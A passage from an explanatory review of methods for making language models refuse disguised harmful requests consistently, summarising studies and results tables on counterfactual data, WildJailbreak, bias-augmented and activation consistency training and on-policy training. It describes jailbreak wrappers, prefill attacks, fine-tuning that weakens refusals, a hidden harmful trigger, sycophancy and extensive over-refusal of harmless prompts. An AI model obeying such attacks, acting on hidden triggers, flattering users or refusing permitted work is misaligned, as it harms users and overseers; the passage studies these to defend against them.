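Researchers developed this method on simpler tasks before they applied it to chatbots. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, worked with classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Such a classifier can learn to use a film's genre as a clue, although genre doesn't determine whether the reviewer liked the film. The researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers then read the rewrites and rejected about 2%.

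They trained a small neural network on the original reviews, on the rewritten ones, and on both.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the network trained on original reviews had learned little that applied to the rewritten ones. The second row shows that the edits do not work by themselves. A network trained only on rewritten reviews failed on the originals, presumably because it had learned different misleading clues. BERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of other text, lost less accuracy when tested on rewritten reviews instead of originals.

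In a second task, Kaushik and colleagues found clearer evidence that the combined data had removed a shortcut. The classifier had to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A network given only the second sentence got about 69% of the original examples right, because the people who wrote the examples had left clues in their wording. After training on second sentences from the combined data, such a network did little better than guessing. This drop is desirable because nobody can judge how two sentences are related by reading only one.

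The same idea can be used for testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that experts make small edits to test examples, usually ones that change the right label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every example in the set right. This is the previous section's worst-case scoring, except that most of the edited examples have a different right answer from the original. The team built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Failing a contrast set shows that a model separates the labels incorrectly, but passing doesn't prove that it separates them correctly, because no expert can write every prompt similar to the original.

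Gardner and colleagues also kept contrast sets out of the training data, because a model might learn new shortcuts from them. This is a serious objection to counterfactual training, since editors tend to make the same kinds of changes repeatedly. One common edit to the film reviews replaced a low rating with a high one, such as three stars out of ten with eight. Similarly, if every harmless prompt about flats says "my own", the model may learn to treat those words as a sign that a request is harmless. It might then help someone who asks how to lock "my own grandmother" out of her flat.

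More varied edits should reduce this risk. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and used a language model to make larger ones. Training on these larger edits made models better at classifying reviews, both on text like the training data and on other kinds. In some settings it worked better than training on human-written edits. For harm verdicts, though, a larger edit is more likely to change several morally relevant facts at once, which makes the right label harder to determine.

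### What harmless lookalikes add

WildJailbreak applies the reasoning of the alarming-word calculation to whole styles of prompt. It has four parts:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 direct requests | 50,050 prompts with similar words or sensitive topics |
| Disguised | 82,728 requests rewritten as jailbreaks | 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful |

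The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples without refusals, plus 50,000 prompts from each part of WildJailbreak. They then repeated the training with some parts left out. In the table below, the first two columns and the last give attack success rates, with the last based on a separate collection of jailbreak templates written by people.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless prompts refused | Separate jailbreak templates |
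|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Both disguised parts | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Disguised harmful part only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |

The model trained without harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It had learned to treat the style of a prompt as a sign of harm. XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, would hardly have revealed this, because the model trained on both harmful parts refused 10.0% of them, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four parts. A test for over-refusal therefore has to include harmless prompts in the same styles as the harmful training prompts.

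The harmless examples also seem to have helped the model refuse harmful requests. Of the separate templates, 44.3% succeeded against the model trained on disguised harmful prompts alone, but only 16.0% succeeded against the model also trained on disguised harmless prompts. This may be because the model has to learn to recognize what a prompt asks for when a suspicious style no longer predicts the label. But the second model probably also trained on more examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added examples being harmless.

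López-Ávila and colleagues used a generator to turn each harmful training prompt into a closely matched pair, consisting of a harmful paraphrase and a benign prompt on the same topic. After refusal training without the benign counterparts, the model refused 91.88% of the harmful prompts in 1,539 held-out pairs, but also 32.94% of the benign ones. Adding 4,986 benign counterparts to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 87.72% for harmful prompts and 4.16% for benign ones.

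These rates also limit the share of pairs in which the model could have got both prompts right, which is the measure that Gardner and colleagues recommend. That share must have been between 59% and 67% before the addition and between 84% and 88% afterwards. The model becoming more willing to answer everything therefore can't explain the improvement. However, the result comes mainly from one model and one topic.

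The amount of harmless data a model needs depends on what else is in the training set. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained only on refusals of political prompts, one configuration's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. This problem was less severe in the WildJailbreak models, perhaps because their training data also included 300,000 ordinary examples.

Harmless lookalikes can also make a model less safe. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) trained models on ordinary instructions, with no refusals, and penalised them for producing text similar in meaning to 1,000 recorded harmful answers. The models still over-refused, and the researchers suspected that the models were reacting to toxic words. To test this, they extracted the toxic words from the harmful prompts and generated five harmless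 prompts for each word, 3,335 in total, and Mixtral wrote the answers.

Llama 7B was less safe when its training set included these examples. A heavier penalty on harmful answers did not restore its safety, and the model began to give non-English answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that text written by another AI system damaged the model's command of language.

The mix of training prompts may also explain the loss of safety. Even if every harmful prompt contained one of the toxic words, only 1,000 of the 4,335 prompts with such words (23%) would have been harmful. The other 77% came with helpful answers, so the model may have learned to answer prompts with those words. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of Mixtral's writing.

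There is some independent evidence that the source of the answers matters. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced an outside dataset's answers to harmless prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and a classifier had checked. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers rose modestly elsewhere. Because the replacement changed both the writer and the checking, it is unclear which made the difference.

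Even with identical prompts, the form of the refusals affects what a model learns. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful prompts with different answers. The model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when the training answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, and 71% when they gave only the reason. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

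The two sets of prompts had the same word counts, so a calculation like the one above could not have predicted this difference. Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal repeated after many harmful prompts becomes associated with the words in those prompts. An explanation that counterfeiting is illegal, by contrast, depends on what the prompt asks for.

### Rewordings of an unseen kind

Developers can't include every kind of rewording in the training data, so the value of augmentation depends on how well it transfers to the kinds they leave out. In the WildJailbreak results, transfer was partial in both directions. Training on plain prompts reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests only from 71.0% to 57.5%. Training on disguised prompts transferred better, reducing the success rate of plain requests from 59.1% to 20.8%, compared with 1.9% after training on plain prompts. A model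 trained on disguised prompts could refuse an elaborate disguise and still answer the plain request because its training set contained no plain harmful requests.

A test made with the same generator as the training data overstates how well the training worked. The model trained on all four parts answered 1.7% of new harmful prompts disguised with the training set's own techniques, but 14.0% of prompts using the separate templates, which is still far below the 66.0% for a model with no safety data. The held-out pairs of López-Ávila and colleagues have the same weakness. Their prompts came from an earlier collection, but the team turned them into pairs with the same method it used for the training data, and had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test sets.

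Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models trained to refuse harmful requests could fail to refuse the same requests reworded in the past tense. Fine-tuning on past-tense examples fixed this, but over-refusal rose with the share of refusals in the training data.

Prompt length can matter in a similar way. López-Ávila and colleagues trained one model on prompts of controlled length and another on paraphrases generated without length control. The first model refused more harmful prompts in every length band, and the gap was largest for prompts of two to eight words. Language models tend to write paraphrases of a typical length, so a developer who doesn't ask for very short ones may get too few.

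The format of a prompt can also determine whether a refusal transfers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, showed that a customer can deliberately weaken refusals by rewriting harmless quiz questions in a style that encourages obedience. The usual defence is to add safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, to the customer's data. Eiras and colleagues first had a language model reword these examples to match the format and style of the customer's prompts.

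They tried both defences on Llama 2 7B with quiz questions in three such styles. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the harmful prompts in one test set and 19% of those in another.

| Safety examples added | Attack success, first test set | Attack success, second test set | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 54% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 54% | 77.6% |
| Reworded to match | 0% | 4% | 76.0% |

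The ordinary examples gave no protection here and made the first result worse, though they helped in many of the other experiments. The reworded examples restored the refusals and reduced accuracy only slightly. In most cases, a mixture with only 1% reworded examples kept the attack success rate on the first test set below 5%. In one setting, the attack success rate stayed above 40% with the alternatives, even when half of the data was safety examples.

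Paraphrasing needs few examples when the developer knows which format to cover. Eiras and colleagues could read the customer's data before rewording their safety examples, but a developer who releases a chatbot to the public does not know what its users will type. With their method, the model tended to refuse more safe prompts than it did with other safety data, though fewer than the 78% it had refused before fine-tuning. A model must also reword the safety examples for each customer, and an attacker could write data to mislead that model.

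### From refusals to moral verdicts

Developers could apply the same procedure to moral verdicts. They could take one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's forum disputes, change an irrelevant detail such as the weather, and keep the verdict. To make a counterfactual pair, they might instead change a relevant fact, such as whether the narrator had promised to attend his sister's wedding.

The edited story is hard to label. When developers train refusals, they can take the label from a company's policy. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the line between political persuasion and information is "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth", but a company can at least choose where to draw it. Readers of the forum have judged the original quarrel but not the version with the broken promise. The developer would have to ask people to judge the new version, or use another model's verdict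 and pass on that model's mistakes. A paraphrase avoids this problem because it keeps the original label, but if people were divided over the original quarrel, repeating a single label across ten paraphrases would teach the model to be certain about a disputed case.

A pair can also teach the model a disputed moral theory. The model learns to be impartial if the developer gives the same label to the stranger and family versions of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, and learns that people may favour their relatives if the labels differ.

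## How can a model be trained to answer a reworded prompt as it answers the plain one?

Paraphrase augmentation needs a label for every prompt, which is hard to supply when people disagree about the right verdict. Consistency training instead takes the model's own response to the original prompt and trains the model to respond the same way to a changed version. Nearly all of the experiments below measure refusals or sycophancy, and only one comes close to testing a moral opinion.

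### Learning from unlabelled text

Researchers used consistency training to save on labelling before they applied it to chatbots, often under the name consistency regularisation. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used it to classify film reviews as positive or negative when few of the reviews had labels. They paraphrased each unlabelled review by translating it into French and back, and trained the model to minimise this quantity:

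average of −log p_θ(y | x) + λ × average of CE(p_θ̄(· | u), p_θ(· | u′))

Here x is a labelled review with label y, u is an unlabelled review and u′ is its paraphrase. The model with weights θ assigns each label a probability p_θ. The cross-entropy CE(a, b) measures how badly the probabilities b predict a label drawn from a, and for a given a it is smallest when b equals a. The training step treats θ̄, a copy of the current weights, as constant, so the model changes its prediction on the paraphrase to match its prediction on the original. The number λ sets the weight of the consistency term and was usually 1.

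Using only 20 labelled reviews, the method got 4.20% of test reviews wrong, which beat the best earlier model, trained on 25,000. Xie and colleagues explain this by linking any two texts that are paraphrases of each other, so that one label can spread to a whole connected group. If P_i is the share of texts in group i, the probability that m labelled texts leave a new text's label unknown is the sum of P_i(1 − P_i)^m over all groups. With 20 labels, this is about one in a million for two equal groups and 82% for a hundred equal groups. Varied paraphrases reduce the number of labels needed by joining small groups.

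The argument assumes that a paraphrase never changes the label, but small losses of meaning add up over successive rewordings. "My own flat" might become "a flat" and then "the flat next door", and consistency training would teach the model to give a request about burglary the same verdict as one about a lockout.

### Ignoring a user's suggestion

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a chatbot's written reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose a wrong answer after a user suggested it, and gave reasoning that defended the answer without mentioning the suggestion. The researchers collected the model's reasoning on each question without a suggestion, then fine-tuned the model to give the same reasoning when a suggestion was added. They called this bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), and it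 did not require anyone to check whether the original reasoning was correct.

The suggestion was a randomly chosen option, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested, which is no better than always agreeing.

The training set had 10,000 of these pairs and 10,000 ordinary instructions. As a control, the team fine-tuned the same model on its own answers to questions without suggestions. They then tested with new questions, using the trained cue and eight others. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it.

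| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

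BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and of the untrained cues by 37%. The control reduced them by 28% and 12%, so about a third of each improvement may have come from further training of any kind. GPT-4 had written 64 paraphrases of the suggestion used as the training cue. When the team used a single wording instead, the effect of the untrained cues fell by only 20%.

BCT needs a clean prompt without the cue. This limits its use when the cue is the order of options, because a list always has some order. Chua and colleagues also suspect that BCT works best when the prompt contains text that the model can learn to ignore.

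Ordinary paraphrases contain no such text, and BCT did not help with them. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the researchers measured the entropy of the model's answers across the ten versions. Entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and one bit if they split evenly between two options. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control. The researchers had trained the model on suggestions and not on paraphrases, so this tests only transfer. Still, a developer who wants stable verdicts across paraphrases shouldn't expect to get them from training against sycophancy.

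Accuracy on clean questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. It fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that tell the model to repeat a user's mistake, because a model that has learned to disregard the mistake gets those tasks wrong.

### From suggestions to jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to both sycophancy and jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, the procedure has four steps:

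1. Take a plainly harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and wrap it in several ways, for instance in a role-play or a long list of harmless requests.
2. Sample the model's answers to the clean prompt and to each wrapped prompt.
3. Keep the pair only if the model refuses the clean prompt and answers the wrapped one.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce its own refusal of the clean prompt when it reads the wrapped one.

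This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on how readily the model initially refused. Training made one pass through them.

For a single example, the loss is −log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt), where y is an answer that the untrained model gave to the clean prompt. Averaged over many sampled answers, this is the cross-entropy between the untrained model's distribution of answers to the clean prompt and the trained model's distribution of answers to the wrapped one. It is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so BCT without a filter would copy the model's randomness along with its verdicts. If the model refused a clean request 80% of the time, the training target for the wrapped version would be an 80% refusal rate. The filter in step 3 raises that target to 100% because it keeps only the refusals.

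The filter also means that all the wrapped prompts in the training set end in refusals, so the model can reduce its loss by learning to refuse whenever it sees a role-play or an odd preamble. The same imbalance led the model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts to refuse more than half of the harmless lookalikes. BCT doesn't require this imbalance, since a developer could also wrap harmless requests and train the model to give its usual helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal.

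### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal numbers rather than its words. As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it.

In a preliminary test, the team copied these numbers from the clean prompt into the model while it read the wrapped prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, then avoided a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying at a single layer achieved only 65%. This kind of copying, known as activation patching, is impractical in a public chatbot because nobody supplies a clean version of each user's prompt. ACT trains the model to produce similar numbers without it, using this loss:

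average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − sg(h₀,t,l(clean))‖²

Here h_θ,t,l is the list of numbers at token t after layer l in the model being trained, and h₀ is the same list in the model before training. The loss is the squared distance between the two lists. If the clean list is (2, 1) and the wrapped list is (5, 5), the squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25.

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the clean numbers as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the distance by moving the clean numbers towards the wrapped ones, or by making both lists zero. The loss would then be at its minimum, but the model would have lost the behaviour it was supposed to copy.

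ACT can compare only tokens that appear in both prompts. Suppose the clean prompt is a sum and the wrapped prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it. Only the sum appears in both. A language model processes tokens from left to right, so the opinion can affect the numbers the model computes for every token of the sum, and ACT trains the model to remove that effect. Irpan and colleagues found that training at every position made the model's behaviour diverge, so they used only the longest run of tokens shared at the end of both prompts.

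If the wrapper comes after the request, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves ACT very little to match. ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks, but less effectively.

### Fewer jailbreaks, and fewer harmless answers

The experiments covered four open models (Gemma 2 at 2 and 27 billion weights, Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion) and Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Two test sets contained harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers, some of which the training had not included. Two others contained harmless prompts that look harmful. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the harmful sets, then the share of prompts answered averaged over the harmless sets.

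| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% / 83% | 19% / 82% | 9% / 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% / 84% | 19% / 85% | 10% / 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% / 94% | 58% / 95% | 27% / 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% / 95% | 48% / 97% | 15% / 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% / 94% | 38% / 88% | 6% / 76% |

BCT stopped more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. On the Gemma models, it lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by two to five percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance with test sets of this size. The drop on Gemini was much larger. ACT barely lowered this share on the Gemma models, but roughly half or more of the attacks still worked on the newer Gemma models.

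The team compared both methods with two alternatives. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its response to the wrapped prompt. DPO therefore uses the same target as BCT but also pushes the model away from its current bad answer. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on what Irpan and colleagues call stale data, meaning refusals that an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had written.

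| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClearHarm attacks succeeding | WildguardTest attacks succeeding | XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Averaged over the tests, the model trained with BCT had an attack success rate of 5.7% and answered 75.5% of harmless prompts. The model trained with ACT had an attack success rate of 38.1% and answered 88.3%. The untrained model's averages, calculated from the same results, were 57.5% and 93.8%. BCT therefore cut successful attacks by about nine tenths, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts refused from about 6% to about 25%.

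Most of that rise comes from the WildJailbreak prompts, as expected when every wrapped prompt in the training set ended in a refusal. The test uses 105 of these prompts, and the fall from 98.1% to 73.1% is too large to be chance. The XSTest sample has only 86 prompts, and the drop there is ten prompts. With 191 harmless prompts in total, the experiment can detect a large increase in over-refusal but can't measure a small one, so it doesn't establish whether ACT made Gemini refuse more harmless prompts.

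The researchers also measured refusals of harmless prompts less reliably than unsafe answers. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. On samples chosen to be difficult, the researchers agreed with its judgements 91% of the time for unsafe answers, but only 79% of the time for refusals of harmless prompts. The judge recorded only whether the model had refused, not how good its answer was.

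The size of the trade-off depends partly on which BCT-trained version the team chose to report. They tried several learning rates and kept the version with the best harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation prompts. Some of the other versions lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety. A developer who cares more about users with harmless requests could have chosen one of those, so the 75.5% figure is specific to the version reported.

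Applying the same harmonic mean to Gemini's test averages gives about 86 for the stale data and 84 for BCT. The ranking is uncertain because there were few harmless prompts, but it suggests that, for refusals, training on a model's own answers was not clearly better than training on its predecessor's.

Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini with ACT and BCT together. Attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time and the model answered 75.7% of harmless prompts, almost the same as with BCT alone. The model trained with BCT alone tended to refuse directly, while the one trained with ACT alone explained more and sometimes stayed in the role-play without giving any useful help.

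### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

Training on an old model's answers could reduce a new model's ability, because those answers may be worse than its own. Old answers also reflect old rules. If a company decides that its assistant should explain refusals instead of giving a stock apology, it must rewrite its collection of refusals, whereas BCT samples new ones from the updated model. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT largely for this second reason. The advantage follows from the method's design, and the experiments did not test it.

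They tested the effect on ability, and the sycophancy experiment gave the clearest result. Its stale answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, in data from Chua and colleagues. The experiment used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The first figure in each cell is how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy without a suggestion.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
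|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% / 81.4% | 86.0% / 90.3% |
| Stale data | 73.0% / 79.7% | 81.4% / 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.5% / 82.9% | 73.0% / 89.6% |
| ACT | 80.1% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% |
| BCT | 79.5% / 82.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

Training on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points and Gemma 3 27B's by less than two. In the jailbreak experiment, the stale refusals came from a model only one generation older. Accuracy on MMLU was 84.9% after training on them and 85.4% after BCT, a difference that could be chance. López-Ávila and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused fewer safe prompts after training on its own answers, which fits the argument for fresh data, although they had also changed the checking. Data from a recent and capable predecessor may therefore be nearly as good as fresh data, but data from a much weaker model can greatly reduce accuracy.

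BCT may have reduced Gemini's ability too. Gemini scored 85.4% after jailbreak training, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiment. If the team scored both experiments in the same way, jailbreak training lowered the score by about five points. The Gemma 3 models show no such loss.

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well in the Gemma models. Gemini already avoided following most wrong suggestions before this training, so it had little room to improve. DPO made it more sycophantic.

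### Matching other parts of the network

ACT matches the running total that passes through the whole network. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried matching two of the parts that contribute to it, the attention heads and the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). In each layer, several attention heads determine how much information each token takes from earlier tokens. An MLP, which is a small network, then processes the result separately for each token.

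MLP consistency training compares the MLP's intermediate values on the tokens shared by the clean and wrapped prompts. Its loss is one minus their cosine similarity, so the loss is zero when the two vectors of values point in the same direction. Attention consistency training compares how each head divides its attention among the tokens. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same.

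Matching internal values greatly reduced the effect of suggested answers to multiple-choice questions. Averaged over five open models, the effect on held-out questions fell to 2% of its original size with attention matching, 4% with ACT and 19% with MLP matching, but only to 78% with BCT. On another sycophancy test, the untrained models agreed with the user 90% of the time, and all four methods left agreement at 78% or more. The near-perfect results may therefore depend on the question format.

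Gautam and colleagues' results for jailbreaks contradict those of Irpan and colleagues. BCT barely changed the average attack success rate on ClearHarm, which was 35% before training and 36% after. MLP matching left it at 37%, and attention matching reduced it to 27%. Both teams tested BCT on Gemma 3 27B. Attack success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0% in Irpan and colleagues' tests, but went from 49% to 51% in Gautam and colleagues' tests.

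The most likely explanation is that Gautam and colleagues trained more lightly. They kept only 65 to 175 clean prompts per model, each with up to four wrappers, and trained a small add-on to the weights for 500 steps. Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights directly and chose the best of several learning rates. So the newer study doesn't establish that BCT is weak against jailbreaks. It also can't be used to rank ACT, because its jailbreak figures for ACT are identical to those for BCT, and Gautam and colleagues say they did not test ACT on jailbreaks.

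Attention matching failed badly on one model, Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model answered 6% of ClearHarm's harmful prompts and 2% and 5% of those in two other sets. Afterwards it answered 27%, 22% and 25%. The paper doesn't explain why. Because the model refused almost all of these prompts to begin with, it had the fewest usable training prompts, and its refusal rate had the furthest to fall.

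Matching also fails against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer so that the model continues in a compliant tone. These words come after the prompt, and a language model's numbers for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The numbers for the prompt are therefore the same with and without the attack, which leaves methods that match them nothing to correct. BCT avoids this problem because it trains the answer itself. It reduced the extra compliance caused by 50 such attacks from 52% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to zero on Gemma 3 27B. No successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

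Matching internal values also worked poorly in long conversations, because the clean prompt was only the original question and most of the conversation had no counterpart to match. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers up to twenty times. On everyday requests, 62% of the model's final replies read as distressed before training. ACT, MLP matching and attention matching raised this to between 85% and 90%, while BCT reduced it to zero. The researchers conclude that developers should match internal values when a wrapper surrounds an otherwise unchanged request, and train the output when the problem develops over the course of an answer or a conversation.

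### A near-moral test and a hidden trigger

In one experiment, Gautam and colleagues placed biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure before a set of questions. One question, whether to choose absolute power or the lives of 100 strangers, calls for something close to a moral verdict. Each fact was harmless by itself, but with 32 facts about a villain, the untrained model often answered in character. Its answers scored 11 out of 100 on a scale where higher is safer.

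After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, all 24 villains scored 100, but so did 20 harmless figures such as Marie Curie. ACT raised the villains' average to 69, and attention matching raised it to 49. The villains also scored 100 after MLP matching, but every harmless figure then scored exactly 60, down from an average of 90. Gautam and colleagues think the model lost its ability to engage with harmless biographies.

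The result shows that BCT can transfer from one irrelevant context to many others, but the four test questions were also in the training set, so it isn't evidence of transfer to new moral questions. The position of the context may also matter. In a further test, a model trained with BCT on the repeated-rejection conversations became less safe when the biographical facts came after the question, and its score fell from 78 to 48.

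BCT also transferred to new wordings of a hidden trigger. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject, such as extreme sports, can make it give harmful answers on others. Developers can limit the damage by adding an instruction that describes the bad behaviour during that training, which ties the behaviour to the instruction. But the instruction then acts as a hidden trigger, and using it again made three models give harmful answers 29–40% of the time. Gautam and colleagues sampled 200 answers without the instruction and trained each model to give those answers with it. The rate of harmful answers fell to nearly zero, and it was at most 3% with paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction.

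*On-policy consistency training* (OPCT) instead trains the model on its own answers to the wrapped prompt. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a frozen copy of the model sees the clean prompt and scores each token of those answers.

### When the plain answer is wrong

All of these methods copy the response to the plain prompt, so they assume that this response is good. If it isn't, the training can make the model consistently unsafe, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. Their filter guards against this by removing requests that the model answers even in plain form, but a developer would need other training to make the model refuse them.

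Filtering is fairly easy for HarmBench because its requests are plainly harmful and a refusal is the right response. For moral verdicts, someone would have to know which of the model's answers were acceptable, and that requires much of the labelling that consistency training was supposed to avoid. It may also be unclear which prompt is the clean one. A developer can delete a user's opinion from a question, but a quarrel has to be told from some point of view. If a model excuses a man when he describes the quarrel himself but blames him when it is told in the third person, training could make either verdict match the other, depending on which version the developer treats as clean.

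## Does it help to train on the answers the model gives to the reworded prompt?

BCT fine-tunes a model on its own answers to clean prompts, which the developer collects before training. Each training step makes the next word of a saved answer more probable, given the wrapped prompt and the answer's earlier words. The model is therefore trained to continue refusals that have already begun. It is never trained on what it would write in response to the wrapped prompt, which after a successful jailbreak is the start of a harmful answer. Training on saved answers also rewards exact wording, so the model may learn a stock apology without learning to recognise what the prompt asks for.

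Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, who proposed OPCT in 2026, argue that this kind of fine-tuning tends to teach surface forms, so the training transfers poorly to new prompts and the model loses ability. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute part of the reasoning ability lost in safety training in general to training on answers that the current model did not generate. They count a model's own saved answers among these.

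### Scoring the model's own attempts

OPCT uses the same pairs of prompts as BCT, but it trains on answers that the model writes during training. Each step works as follows:

1. The model in training, called the student, reads the wrapped prompt and writes one or more answers.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the clean prompt followed by the student's answer. It writes nothing, but computes how probable it finds each token.
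3. Each token receives a penalty, which is the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less probable and tokens with low penalties more probable.

For an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

average over y of Σ_t log [ p_θ(y_t | wrapped, y_<t) / p₀(y_t | clean, y_<t) ]

where p_θ is the student, p₀ is the teacher and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The average is over answers sampled from the student. This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when student and teacher give every answer the same probability.

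Suppose the first token of an answer either begins to comply or begins to refuse.

| First token | Student | Teacher | Log ratio | Log ratio × student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 60% | 2% | 3.40 | 2.04 |
| Refuse | 40% | 98% | −0.90 | −0.36 |

The divergence is the sum of the last column, about 1.68 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training moves the student to 10% and 90%, the divergence falls to 0.08.

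BCT's loss weights the outcomes by the teacher's probabilities instead, which gives a divergence of 0.81 nats here. In practice, BCT also trains on a few saved answers, so it favours their wording. OPCT penalises a student only slightly for refusing in different words, as long as the teacher also gives those words a reasonable probability.

The teacher's scores may be less useful later in an answer. Once the student has written several compliant words, the teacher's scores depend on those words too, so it may score a compliant continuation as likely. Prefill attacks exploit the same tendency. Most of the useful signal may therefore come from the first few tokens.

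### Refusals under attack

Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each wrapped in a role-play or an invented scenario. They tested the models on other requests with a static test, which used one prepared jailbreak per request, and an adaptive test. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker could revise its prompt after each failure, and an attack counted as successful if any of 40 attempts worked. The table gives attack success rates.

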